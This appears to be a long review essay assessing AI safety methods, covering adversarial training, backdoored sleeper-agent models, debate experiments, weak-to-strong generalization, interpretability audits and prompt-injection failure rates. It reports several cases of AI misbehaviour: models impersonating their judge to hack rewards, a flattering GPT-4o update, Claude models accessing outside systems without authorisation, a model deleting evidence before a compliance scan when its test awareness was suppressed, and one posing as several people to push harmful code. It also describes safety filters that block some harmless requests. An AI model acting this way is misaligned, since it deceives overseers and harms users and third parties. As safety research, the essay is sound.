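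The earlier version also reported, based on an informal experiment, that the tool let contractors produce failures ten times as fast. The figures in the final paper imply a speed-up of 1.5 to 1.7 times.

### Redwood's correction

Four months after the first announcement, Redwood Research published a correction, *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project*. The team wrote that the tone of the original post had been "too positive" and that it regretted giving a misleading impression of what it had accomplished. The project had fallen well short of its target and produced much less progress on alignment than the team had hoped. Adversarial training had also not removed the worst failures. After the paper came out, a team member took about 40 minutes to find a glaring injury that the filter rated as almost certainly harmless.

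The correction also casts doubt on the doubled times. Redwood Research suspected that much of the gain came from the filter learning to spot signs of the contractors' examples. It would then flag more text that looked like an attack without getting any better at recognizing injuries. The experiment could not rule this out, because both timed tests used kinds of attack that had been part of the training. Filters trained only on the earlier rounds also took longer to defeat with the tool, which suggests some wider benefit, but those attacks had the same purpose and came from a similar group of contractors.

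The team did not conclude that adversarial training doesn't work. Its small models had failed to learn properly from the adversarial examples. Contractors mostly submitted borderline cases, such as a sentence that only hinted at an injury, so the filter had little chance to learn from blatant ones. The team had also updated the filter only once while collecting examples with the tool, so contractors could keep reusing the same tricks. A better-run project might have done much better, but the team proposed these explanations after seeing the results and had not yet tested them.

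More fundamentally, the task did not match Redwood's hope of making progress against deceptive alignment, in which a model misbehaves on purpose. Redwood's filter usually failed because it did not recognize that someone had been hurt. A larger model would make fewer such mistakes, but that would reveal little about whether training could prevent deliberate ones. The team recommended that future experiments use failures that require skill, so that a model could avoid them by choosing not to cause them.

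### Behaviour that survives the training

In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues tested something closer to deliberate misbehaviour. They trained language models to behave normally until a particular trigger appeared in the input, and then to pursue a harmful goal. They then gave the models standard safety training, including adversarial training. *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025), a survey of the field, reports that the hidden behaviour could survive all of this training. In some cases, adversarial training taught the models to recognise their triggers more precisely, which made the behaviour harder to notice.

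This can happen because adversarial training corrects a model only on the inputs where someone has found bad behaviour. The training can remove the behaviour or restrict it to the exact trigger, and both outcomes look like success to a tester who doesn't know the trigger. Redwood suspected something similar about its filter, but the consequences here would be worse because the developer would have more confidence in a model that was still dangerous.

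The experiment shows that adversarial training can fail in this way, but not how often it would. The researchers planted the behaviour and then tested whether safety training could remove it. A harmful aim that developed by accident might be less firmly fixed, and adversarial training that started early enough might prevent it. The survey also mentions that an early version of Claude Opus 4 sometimes continued a deception when testers asked follow-up questions, but this doesn't show whether adversarial training would have removed the behaviour.

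Language models sometimes learn to resist attacks that weren't in their training examples. In OpenAI's work on the instruction hierarchy, this resistance extended to jailbreaks, which supports the promise that such training will make misuse harder. The result provides little evidence that the training would remove a concealed aim. People who test for jailbreaks know what a failure looks like and can keep searching for one, whereas a hidden trigger may never come up in testing.

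## Controlled tests of scalable oversight

Scalable oversight is meant to catch mistakes that people find hard to recognise. This makes the methods difficult to test, because scoring the results requires knowing the right answers. Researchers therefore use questions they can already answer and weaken the judge, either by hiding part of the evidence from a person or by having a small model judge a larger one. They then compare the verdicts with the answers they withheld from the judge.

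### The image game

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) made the boldest promise, hypothesising that the best possible play in a debate would yield honest information "far beyond the capabilities of the human judge". This hypothesis depends on the paper's central claim that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie.

A question about prime numbers shows how a weak judge might settle a hard dispute. There are 25 primes below 100, but suppose a debater, Alice, says there are 26. She has to split her total, and says that 15 are below 50 and 11 are above. Her opponent, Bob, says the second number is wrong, so she has to split that too. After a few more rounds, she has to claim that a particular number, such as 91, is prime. The judge only has to see that 91 is 7 × 13, and never needs to count the primes. With perfect debaters, a judge capable only of quick checks could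 settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes. Irving and colleagues offered this result only as an analogy, since real debaters are not perfect.

Their experiment was much simpler. Two programs saw a handwritten digit that the judge, an image classifier, could not see. One named the true digit and the other a false one, and they took turns revealing single pixels to the judge. Given six random pixels, the judge recognised 59.4% of the digits. After a debate over six pixels, it chose the honest program's answer 88.9% of the time. With four pixels, the figures were 48.2% and 85.2%. Much of the gain came from a rule that the dishonest program had to commit to one false digit at the start. Without this rule, the honest program won only 74.4% of games with six pixels and 59.7% with four.

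Debaters could not lie about a pixel, but most real arguments contain statements that could be false. The experiment also used random pixels as its baseline, so it did not test whether one honest helper would have done as well as two opponents. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) called the results promising but raised the questions of whether the truth is still easier to defend when statements are hard to check, and whether people can judge debaters who are better than they are at persuasion and deception.

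### Debates about stories

Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022), in *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, tested debate with human judges. Most questions were about science fiction stories of about 5,000 words, and each question had two possible answers. Hired writers argued for each answer and picked supporting quotations. The 194 judges then had 90 seconds to search the story. Sometimes they also saw the arguments and quotations, sometimes only the quotations, and sometimes neither. Judges answered more accurately when they saw the quotations, but adding the arguments did not improve their accuracy further.

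One possible reason was that the writers never responded to each other. In *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022), the same team added rebuttals and gave five minutes to 16 judges who had done well in a pilot, but the arguments still did not help.

*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) changed the task so that judges could not open the story. They saw only short quotations that the debaters chose to reveal, but they could ask questions and decide when to end the debate. Most of the debaters came from New York University's debate team. The study now compared debate with consultancy, in which a single adviser argued for the wrong answer half the time. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) also hid the story from judges, but used language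 models as debaters and both people and models as judges.

| Experiment | Judge's access to the story | Correct without debate | Correct with debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single arguments, 2022 | 90 seconds | 72–74% (quotations) | 68–72% |
| Arguments and rebuttals, 2022 | 5 minutes | 75% (quotations) | 72% |
| Human debaters, 2023 | Quotations only | 74% (consultancy) | 84% |
| GPT-4 debaters, 2023 | Quotations only | 80% (consultancy) | 78% |
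| AI debaters, AI judges, 2024 | Quotations only | 48% (unaided), 54% (consultancy) | 76% |
| AI debaters, human judges, 2024 | Quotations only | 60% (unaided), 78% (consultancy) | 88% |

The later results look better partly because the judges started with so little information. A judge who can search the story gains less from debaters quoting passages than one who depends on them for every fact. Consultancy is also fairly easy to beat, because the consultant argues for the wrong answer half the time. Michael and colleagues chose it to represent the worst case of training on human feedback, in which raters can't tell true answers from convincing ones, so a ten-point lead over it does not imply the same lead over the advice people normally get from an AI system.

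The promise was about systems more capable than the judge, so the most important results are those that show what happens as debaters improve. Khan and colleagues had models write up to 16 versions of each argument and kept the one that another model rated most persuasive. Judges became more accurate as debaters became more persuasive, because the debater with the right answer gained more. More persuasive consultants made judges less accurate. The 2023 results follow the same pattern. Skilled people made better debaters than GPT-4, but when they were consultants defending the wrong answer, they deceived the judge 40% of the time, compared with 13% for GPT-4.

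This is the best evidence for debate from the reading experiments, but it depends on favourable conditions. Debaters could prove that their quotations were genuine, and Khan and colleagues point out that without such proof a liar could have invented a different story. Training that encouraged honesty might also have made their models poor liars. Michael and colleagues could not rule out a winning strategy for liars that none of their debaters had discovered.

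### Judges who see the same evidence

In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) at Google DeepMind asked whether debate still helps when the judge lacks ability and not just information. They used nine tasks with 128 questions each. In three tasks, the debaters had an article that the judge couldn't read. In the other six, which included mathematics, logic and graduate-level science, the judge and debaters saw the same material. Gemini 1.5 Pro argued both sides, and four models of different strengths acted as judges.

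Debate beat consultancy on every task. Compared with asking the judge directly, though, debate clearly helped only on tasks with an article hidden from the judge, and even there it did not beat giving the judge the article. On the other tasks the advantage was small or absent. Kenton and colleagues suggested that the judges might have done better if trained to judge debates.

The researchers also let the models choose which answer to defend. A consultant convinced the judge equally often whether it had chosen the right answer or the wrong one. In debates, the judge accepted slightly fewer right choices but rejected many more wrong ones. A developer who trained a model on the debate verdicts would therefore be less likely to reinforce its mistakes.

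*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* offers an explanation for the mixed results. The researchers used programming problems and visual puzzles, where a program can check every answer. A strong model proposed a solution, a critic agreed or disagreed with it, and a weaker model judged whether it was correct. In three of the five pairings of strong and weak models, adding the critic raised the judge's score (the average of its F1 for right and for wrong solutions) by 7 to 16 points over consultancy, mostly because the judge accepted fewer wrong solutions. The other two pairings showed no effect.

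In the three successful pairings, the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge at this, and the judge tended to summarise the critic's objections without checking them. Five pairings are too few to establish a rule, especially as the successful ones also used the most capable models. If the rule holds, developers could test a critic on problems with known answers before relying on it.

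The largest recent trial with people gives debate modest support. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, recruited 507 people for five experiments on little-known scientific and technical developments. Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides. People's accuracy rose from 41.3% before a debate to 57.6% after it, while consultancy made no significant difference (51.3% before, 48.8% after). But the debate group started well below the 50% expected from guessing and finished only a little above it. Combining several people's votes, weighted by confidence, raised accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%.

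AI judges did not benefit consistently. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, but Gemma 3 4B, a small open model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. This is a problem for automating oversight, since people can't read a debate about every answer a model gives.

Very weak judges may do better when models cooperate than when they debate. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) describes a procedure in which two models try to resolve their disagreement step by step instead of trying to win. Compared with debate, it gave an average gain of 6.3% with the weakest judge, but losses of 3.7% and 2.8% with two stronger judges.

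### Critiques without a debate

In the experiments with programming problems and puzzles, the judge did just as well without the rebuttals. One independent critique may therefore provide most of the benefit with less work.

OpenAI had tested this simpler kind of help in 2024 with CriticGPT. McAleese and colleagues had contractors plant bugs in code written by ChatGPT, so the researchers knew what a reviewer should find. They also used code that contained ChatGPT's own mistakes. CriticGPT caught more bugs than paid human reviewers did. Reviewers who could use its critiques also wrote better reviews than those working alone, and other contractors preferred the assisted reviews more than 60% of the time.

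CriticGPT also reported bugs that did not exist and flagged trivial problems. A reviewer who believed a false report could mark good code as faulty, which they might not have done alone. But people working with CriticGPT caught about as many bugs as it did alone and reported fewer false ones. The trial therefore supports the promise that AI critiques help people check AI work, at least for short pieces of code, where a person can verify a reported bug by looking at the line in question.

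### Training against a judge

Better verdicts matter for safety only if they lead to better models. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, tested this link on mathematics problems. They trained a version of Gemini 2.5 Flash and used the weaker Flash Lite as the judge. In the ordinary method, the judge voted eight times on whether a solution was correct, and the reward was r, the share of favourable votes. In debate training, the model being trained also played a critic, which argued against the solution before the vote and received a reward of 1 − r.

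Under the ordinary method, the model learned to cheat by inserting comments that impersonated the judge or a critic. By 60% of the way through training, it did so in almost every answer. Its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. With debate, accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% under the ordinary method, and stayed close to the peak. Staying there matters more than the two extra points, because on work without known answers, a developer could not tell when accuracy had started to fall and so would not know when to stop training.

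Debate training did not make the debaters honest, however. In early runs the critic won almost every debate by writing at great length, until the researchers limited it to 150 words. Kenton and colleagues think that critics will probably learn to exploit the judge unless developers take such measures. When the researchers weakened the judge further, the critic bluffed and made up quotations. Letting the first player reply to the critic recovered much of the lost accuracy, although that player also became more aggressive.

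Kenton and colleagues contrast their result with concurrent work by Wells and colleagues, in which debate training made solutions more accurate but the critic increasingly exploited the judge. Kenton's team suggests that the problems in that work were too easy for the model, which solved most of them before training. Whether or not they are right, the benefits of debate training seem to depend on details that a developer would have to tune.

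### A widening gap in ability

The judges in these experiments were usually only somewhat weaker than the debaters. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, estimated what would happen with larger gaps. They played oversight games between many pairs of models and gave each model Elo ratings, the system used in chess. If the overseer's rating in a game is G and the other model's is H, the overseer wins with probability

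p = 1 / (1 + 10^((H − G)/400))

With equal ratings, p is 50%. A 400-point disadvantage lowers it to about 9%. The researchers then compared these ratings with each model's rating for general ability.

Debate did well by this measure. On TruthfulQA, a test about common misconceptions, more capable models were better judges but not better at misleading a judge. This result may overstate how well debate works. Ren and colleagues found that more capable models tend to do better on TruthfulQA anyway, so the better judges may simply have known more of the answers.

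Engels and colleagues also modelled a chain in which a trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then oversees the next, and every step has to succeed. For a general gap of 400 points, they estimated that oversight through debate would succeed 51.7% of the time. Their estimates were much lower for the other three games, which involved finding hidden enemies, sabotaged code or an AI trying to escape. Success rates in all four games fell as the overseen system became stronger.

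These estimates come from simplified games, and nobody would supervise a dangerous system with a single debate. But a 50% chance of success is far from the assurance the original promise seemed to offer, and the trend is toward worse odds.

### The obfuscated arguments problem

More skilled debaters may also find a strategy that the trials did not test. In 2020 Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano described the obfuscated arguments problem, in which a dishonest debater presents a long argument with a flaw that nobody can find.

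In the dispute about primes, Bob won because he could always tell which half of the range Alice had miscounted. Suppose instead that the range contains about a million numbers and neither debater can count that far. Bob has good evidence that Alice's total is wrong but doesn't know where the mistake is. Narrowing the range to a single number takes about 20 halvings, so if there is one mistake and Bob guesses each time, his chance of finding it is 1 in 2²⁰, or about one in a million. Questioning Alice won't help, because she doesn't know where the mistake is either. The judge can't reject a long argument just because Bob fails to refute it in detail, because then true conclusions that need long arguments would lose too.

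A lie can therefore be easier to tell than to refute, even when both debaters are equally able. The reading experiments provide little evidence of how often this would happen. Michael and colleagues attributed only 4% of the judges' errors in human debates to confusing exchanges, but a question about a short story is unlikely to involve a million-step argument.

Theorists have proposed new rules for debate in response. In doubly-efficient debate, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues introduced in 2023, the honest debater needs only a manageable amount of computation, and a dishonest opponent gains nothing from having exponentially more. But the honest debater must be able to work through the steps that justify the answer, so the method does not cover cases in which a debater has good reason to believe a conclusion but no complete argument for it.

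Prover-estimator debate, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues proposed in 2025, removes the need to find the flaw in an argument. The prover breaks a claim into smaller claims, and the estimator gives a probability for each. The prover then picks a probability to dispute, and they repeat the process on that smaller claim. The estimator can express serious doubt about an argument without identifying a faulty step. For example, if an argument has 1,000 independent steps and fails if any one is wrong, giving each step a 99.9% chance of being right implies only a 37% chance that the whole argument is sound.

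The same treatment could also undermine a valid argument with 1,000 steps. The mathematical guarantee therefore assumes that true claims have stable arguments, whose conclusions do not depend on tiny changes in the probabilities. No one knows whether the important questions about advanced AI have such arguments. The debate trials of 2026 used simpler rules, so they did not test this reply.

### Weak supervisors and strong students

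In tests of weak-to-strong generalization, the strong model (the student) has to see past the mistakes in the labels of its weaker supervisor. Researchers also train a copy of the strong model on correct answers to serve as a ceiling. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) gives the standard measure, performance gap recovered (PGR):

PGR = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

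Suppose the supervisor gets 60% of questions right, the student 72% and the ceiling model 80%. The student has recovered 12 points of the 20-point gap between the supervisor and the ceiling, so its PGR is 60%. A student that copied its supervisor would have a PGR of 0, and one that did worse would have a negative PGR.

Burns and colleagues at OpenAI introduced the method in 2023 as part of the company's Superalignment effort. They trained GPT-4 on labels from a model about as capable as GPT-2. The student reached roughly the level of GPT-3.5 on language tasks, recovering nearly 80% of the gap, but only after they added a training term that rewarded it for confidence in its own answers. Students typically recovered only about 10% of the gap when predicting which chatbot answers people prefer. This was the most discouraging result, because that task is closest to how developers train models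 to behave well.

Burns and colleagues gave two reasons the experiment could be easier than the real problem. First, a future model trained on so much human writing may be very good at predicting human errors and might learn to reproduce them. GPT-4 had no comparable exposure to the errors of its small supervisor. Second, GPT-4's training data probably included examples of people performing similar tasks, so the weak labels may only have drawn out abilities it already had. There may be no such examples for abilities that no person has.

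Later work has extended the finding but also shown its limits. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Failure Trajectories* (2025), strong models that learned from weaker ones on tasks requiring a series of actions consistently outperformed their supervisors and recovered up to 39.4% of the ceiling model's performance. *Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization* (2025) reports larger gains when the two models were closer in size, which is unhelpful for supervising systems far beyond human ability. However, larger students also made better use of weak labels.

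A change in the data can remove the benefit of training a stronger "student" model on labels from a weaker "supervisor". *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (2025) tested image classifiers on 19 kinds of corrupted picture, and the student did worse than its supervisor on 11 of them. *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* (2025) analyzes a mathematical model in which brief training on weak labels does not reliably lead to the right answers, even with unlimited data, because the weak labels and the student's earlier training are both biased.

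PGR also depends heavily on the baseline. Kenton and colleagues report that debate training recovered 45% of the gap in their mathematics experiment, or 2.1 of the 4.7 points between ordinary AI feedback (72.6%) and training with an automatic answer checker (77.3%). The original definition measures from the judge's own accuracy, which was 66.7%. From that baseline, debate training recovered 76% of the gap, but ordinary AI feedback already recovered 56%. A high PGR does not guarantee a safe model, because an average can't show whether the few remaining errors are harmless or dangerous.

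### What known answers leave out

Most of these findings required questions with known answers. The model that impersonated its judge received increasing reward, and only a comparison with the correct answers showed that it was getting worse at mathematics. Failures on such questions are also informative, because a method that does not help when the answers are clear is unlikely to be enough for harder work.

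Success is harder to interpret. One design, called sandwiching, uses questions that experts can answer but the judges can't, so an expert can check whether the judges were right. In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) found that people who chatted with an unreliable assistant did better than the assistant alone and better than they did unaided. Researchers wouldn't have that expert check for systems more capable than any expert.

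The questions in these tests also have one agreed answer, usually backed by a text, a program or a calculation. Much of the work people will want to supervise has no such answer, including research plans, summaries of huge sets of documents and decisions that involve competing values. Kenton and colleagues expect persuasive but wrong arguments to be harder to detect in such work. Even in mathematics they scored only the final answer, so a model could get full marks despite bad reasoning. None of these trials tested whether a judge could expose a model that had developed a harmful aim on its own and was trying to hide it.

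A judge's confidence might help flag wrong answers when there is no answer key. Khan and colleagues found that people who had read a debate and were at least 75% confident were right 94% of the time. Carro and colleagues found that people who rated their confidence at 75 or more out of 100 were right only 74% of the time. The two teams used slightly different scales, but confidence seems to have been a much better sign of accuracy on questions about stories than on questions about unfamiliar science. A developer facing a new kind of question that nobody can check would not know which accuracy rate was closer to the truth.

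## What deployed systems show

Once a safety method is used in a released model, it faces real users and determined attackers, and nobody has a set of known correct answers to score it against. Outsiders learn how it performed mostly from system cards and from what labs publish after something goes wrong. These documents usually show whether a lab used the method on a deployed system, but they are much less useful for judging whether it reduced harm.

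### Preference training and a sycophantic update

Training on human preferences is now a routine part of building chatbots. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company updates ChatGPT's models. Developers first train a model on ideal responses written by people or existing models, then train it further on reward signals for whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, whether it follows OpenAI's written rules for its models, and whether users like it.

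AI feedback is in regular use too. Anthropic still trains Claude partly on a model's judgements of Claude's answers, the method it announced in 2022 as Constitutional AI. OpenAI does not mention debate, weak-to-strong generalization or CriticGPT in its description.

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday 27 April the company had noticed a problem, and late that night it changed the model's system prompt to limit the damage. The next day it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

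OpenAI first explained, in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. Its fuller account of 2 May describes several changes, involving user feedback, memory and fresher data, that had each looked beneficial alone. One added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that the changes together had weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check, and that users' ratings sometimes favour agreeable answers. It called this an early assessment and reported no experiment that removed one change at a time.

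Researchers already knew that preference training can reward whatever pleases the rater. It is more worrying that the problem got through a large company's checks. OpenAI got good results in its automated tests, but none of its release checks measured sycophancy, although it had research under way on related problems. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off. OpenAI overruled them because a small group of users who tried the new version liked it, and later said that decision was wrong.

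OpenAI's user trial had a comparison group, which evidence about deployed safety methods usually lacks. But it compared how much people liked the two versions, and flattery can raise that score.

Preference training gives developers a great deal of control over a model, and the result depends on what they reward. The signal that had restrained sycophancy in ChatGPT was also a reward signal, so the update doesn't show that preference training makes chatbots worse overall. OpenAI kept the method and promised better checks, including tests for sycophancy and a rule that bad behaviour can block a launch. It published no figures on harm to users before or after the update, so we can't tell from its account whether the method has made ChatGPT safer on balance.

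### Using AI to search 481 million transcripts

Labs also use AI to supervise AI outside training. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems during cybersecurity tests. The testers had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the internet.

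Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes how the company looked for more incidents. Its first search relied on AI agents and covered about 141,000 transcripts, but missed a set of transcripts in which Claude also had internet access. Anthropic found these in August while assembling material for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, and they contained a fourth incident. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. This search found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

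Nobody could read 9.2 million transcripts unaided, so this search used AI for the intended purpose of scalable oversight. It resembles AI critiques more than debate, since one model reads and reports. But finding four known incidents again is a fairly easy test, and the fourth was first discovered because Anthropic was preparing material for an outsider. The search also came after the harm, so its benefit depends on whether it prevents a repeat.

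In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models from "very low" to "low", explaining that it was more uncertain after the incidents.

### The audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5

Interpretability's clearest success on a commercial model came in Anthropic's audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025. One test put the model in 100 invented scenarios, each with a tempting opportunity to misbehave. An older model, Claude Sonnet 4, had misbehaved in about 11% of them. Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved in none, but more than 80% of its answers included a remark that the situation looked like a test. The perfect score could therefore mean that the model had improved, or that it behaved well because it recognized the test.

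Anthropic's system card for the model describes how researchers tried to tell these explanations apart. They looked for patterns in the model's activations that stood for the idea of a test or a fictional situation, and then suppressed them. The simplest patterns came from pairs of prompts. The researchers recorded the activations at the last token of "The following is a fictional scenario" and of "The following is a real scenario", and subtracted one from the other:

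v = h(fictional) − h(real)

The result, v, is a steering vector that points from "real" towards "fictional". During the test, the researchers replaced the activations h at every token with h − c·v, which pushed the model towards treating the scenario as real. Too weak a push has no effect and too strong a push makes the model write nonsense, so they adjusted c, which sets the strength, by trial and error and discarded garbled answers.

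The researchers made four vectors from pairs of prompts and also tried ten SAE features. Four of those features, including one labelled "Fake or suspicious content", had become more active in misalignment tests as training went on. They found the other six less systematically, for example by checking which were active when the model said it was being tested.

Suppressing any of the 14 made Sonnet 4.5 mention testing much less often. Misbehaviour rose to 8–9% at most, and for most of the 14 it was between 1% and 5% or stayed at zero. The researchers then pushed the model equally hard along ten random SAE features. It mentioned testing somewhat less often but never misbehaved, so the earlier misbehaviour was probably not a side effect of disturbing the model in general.

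In one scenario, Claude is a company's AI assistant and has been sharing confidential techniques with students. It learns that a compliance scan is coming and that it could delete the evidence during a maintenance window without leaving a record. Sonnet 4.5 normally refused to delete the evidence and promised to be open about what it had done. When the researchers suppressed a vector representing the idea of being tested, the model did its routine work and then deleted the files. Its normal answer had not mentioned a test, which suggests that the model can act on a suspicion it doesn't express. Suppressing the vector may also have impaired its reasoning, since it deleted the files without discussing whether it should.

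The effect varied between tests:

| Test | Answers that mention being tested | Misbehaviour normally | Misbehaviour with awareness suppressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 tempting scenarios | Over 80% | 0% | Up to 8–9% |
| Sabotaging research, 50 prompts | 100% | 0% | Up to a few per cent |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0% | 0% |

Google DeepMind's interpretability team argues in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that the audit's tests had stopped measuring alignment and were measuring the model's awareness of being evaluated, until interpretability researchers repaired them. Anthropic's results support a weaker version of this. Even with its awareness suppressed, Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved less than Sonnet 4, which had sabotaged research in more than 40% of cases. Under the same treatment, a version of Sonnet 4.5 from partway through training misbehaved more than the final version, and sometimes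 more than Sonnet 4, so later training had probably improved the model's behaviour as well as its ability to spot tests. Transformer likewise concluded in *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested* that the results do not suggest a secretly misaligned model.

The true rate is unknown. It could be higher than 8–9% if the suppression was incomplete, or lower if the vectors carried some information about ethics along with the idea of a test. Anthropic thought the second possibility less likely because the pairs of prompts do not refer to good or bad behaviour.

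Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) deserve only part of the credit for the audit's results. According to the Google DeepMind team, the most effective tool was a steering vector made from a single pair of prompts, and SAEs did not beat it despite years of effort. Similarly, in controlled tests, simpler methods usually did at least as well when researchers knew what they were looking for. But SAE features did show that the model's internal representation of fake content had grown stronger during training. In a separate set of longer conversations, the "Fake or suspicious content" feature was one of two patterns whose suppression increased several kinds of worrying behaviour. The labs' 2024 hope that features would help to monitor and steer models was therefore partly right, although a simpler tool steered them at least as well.

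The audit produced a more accurate measurement. More realistic tests were an obvious alternative, but the Google DeepMind team expects them to become very difficult to write as models improve. The experiment did not itself make Sonnet 4.5 safer, and Anthropic's conclusion was reassuring enough that it gave no reason to hold the model back.

### What later system cards report

Models continued to recognise when they were being tested, which made some results hard to trust. When Anthropic released Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, it withheld the full results of a set of scenarios about blackmail, murder and framing someone for financial crimes. The company explained, in a passage that the programmer Simon Willison quotes, that Haiku had often recognised the scenarios as tests and that it did not trust the results to reflect the model's real behaviour.

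Anthropic still uses interpretability in its release testing. In its June 2026 card for Claude Fable 5, Anthropic uses it to help assess why the model sometimes takes reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goals. The November card for Mythos 5.2 also has a section on the model's internals, as *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes. Together with the discovery that faulty training data had made an early Claude Opus 4.6 answer in Russian, these cards are good evidence of adoption. However, all of these uses are diagnostic, and only the Russian diagnosis pointed to a specific fault that developers could repair.

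Interpretability has also not removed the problem it exposed in Sonnet 4.5, that models can recognise when they are being tested. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists among its limitations that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes. In a test by the UK's AI Security Institute, Claude Mythos 5 posed as several people online and pressed a real software developer to accept harmful code. Newer models behaved better, but XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and the institute disagree about whether training had improved them or they had noticed the test. Repeating the Sonnet 4.5 experiment on those models would help settle the dispute.

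### How often prompt injection still works

Companies have used adversarial training in products mainly to defend against prompt injection. Google DeepMind and OpenAI were already using it for Gemini and Atlas when they announced it. OpenAI also said in its account of the GPT-4o update that it had extensive tests of the instruction hierarchy.

Anthropic publishes detailed failure rates. The figures below come from two articles in The Decoder, *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* and *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, and from VentureBeat's reports on two other system cards. Gray Swan is a security firm that runs its own prompt injection tests.

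| Model | Test | Attempts | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5, November 2025 | Gray Swan, very strong attacks | 1 / 10 / 100 | 4.7% / 33.6% / 63% |
| Opus 4.6, February 2026 | Writing code | 200 | 0% |
| Opus 4.6, February 2026 | Operating a graphical interface, no extra safeguards | 1 / 200 | 17.8% / 78.6% |
| Opus 4.6, February 2026 | The same, with safeguards | 200 | 57.1% |
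| Opus 4.8, May 2026 | Browsing, no extra safeguards | 1 | 31.5% |
| Opus 4.8, May 2026 | Browsing, with safeguards | 1 | 0.5% |
| Opus 4.8, May 2026 | Gray Swan | 15 | 5.5% |
| Opus 5, July 2026 | Gray Swan | 15 | 2.0% |
| Opus 5, July 2026 | Browsing, 129 scenarios | Not stated | 0% |

Failure rates are clearly falling where the test stays the same, as it does between Opus 4.8 and Opus 5. Comparisons across different tests mean little, because Opus 4.6 never failed while writing code but failed in most scenarios when an attacker could make repeated attempts against a graphical interface.

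The number of attempts matters as much as the setting. If each attempt had the same independent chance p of success, an attacker who tried n times would get through with probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. For Opus 4.5, with p = 4.7%, that gives 38% after ten attempts and 99% after 100. The measured rates were lower, at 33.6% and 63%, so attacks seem to keep failing in some scenarios even after many attempts. Still, a company that reported only the 4.7% would greatly understate the danger from a persistent attacker.

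A measured failure rate of zero can also be misleading. If the 129 browsing scenarios were a random sample of the attacks users will face, a true failure rate of 2.3% would still produce zero failures about one time in twenty. But real attackers deliberately look for whatever still works, including methods nobody had thought of when the testers wrote the scenarios.

The figures for Opus 4.8 show how hard it is to tell how much adversarial training helped. Without extra safeguards, 31.5% of attempts against the browsing agent succeeded, compared with 50.7% for Sonnet 4.6. Safeguards then cut the rate to 0.5%, so they provided most of the finished product's protection. The model's lower rate without safeguards could be due to adversarial training, greater general ability, or the difference in size between the Sonnet and Opus lines. Anthropic could separate these causes by training the same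 model without the adversarial examples, as Redwood did with its filter, but that is expensive for a model of this size.

OpenAI discloses less. According to VentureBeat, its April 2026 system card for GPT-5.5 covers prompt injection in a single section, on attacks through connectors, which link the model to outside services. OpenAI tested only known attacks, which are an easier test than unforeseen ones, as its own 2019 research showed. It reported a robustness score, where higher is better, so readers can't compare the result directly with Anthropic's failure rates.

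The labs do not promise a complete fix. In December 2025, OpenAI's view was that prompt injection may never be fully solved. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* describes a 1% success rate against an adaptive attacker as a "meaningful risk". Opus 5's results are much better than most people would have expected then, and The Decoder reports that Anthropic considers the model nearly immune in Anthropic's own software. Still, 2% of Gray Swan's attacks worked within 15 attempts. The labs have made attacks harder on their own tests, as they promised, but it is unknown how many real users this has saved from an attack.

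Filters meant to prevent misuse also block some harmless requests. Anthropic reports that it has found no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak for Fable 5.1. But it chose a wider safety margin for that model's filters because the model is better at hacking, and it expects them to keep blocking some harmless requests. Redwood's filter also blocked harmless content to keep its failure rate low.

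### Outside checks on the labs' reports

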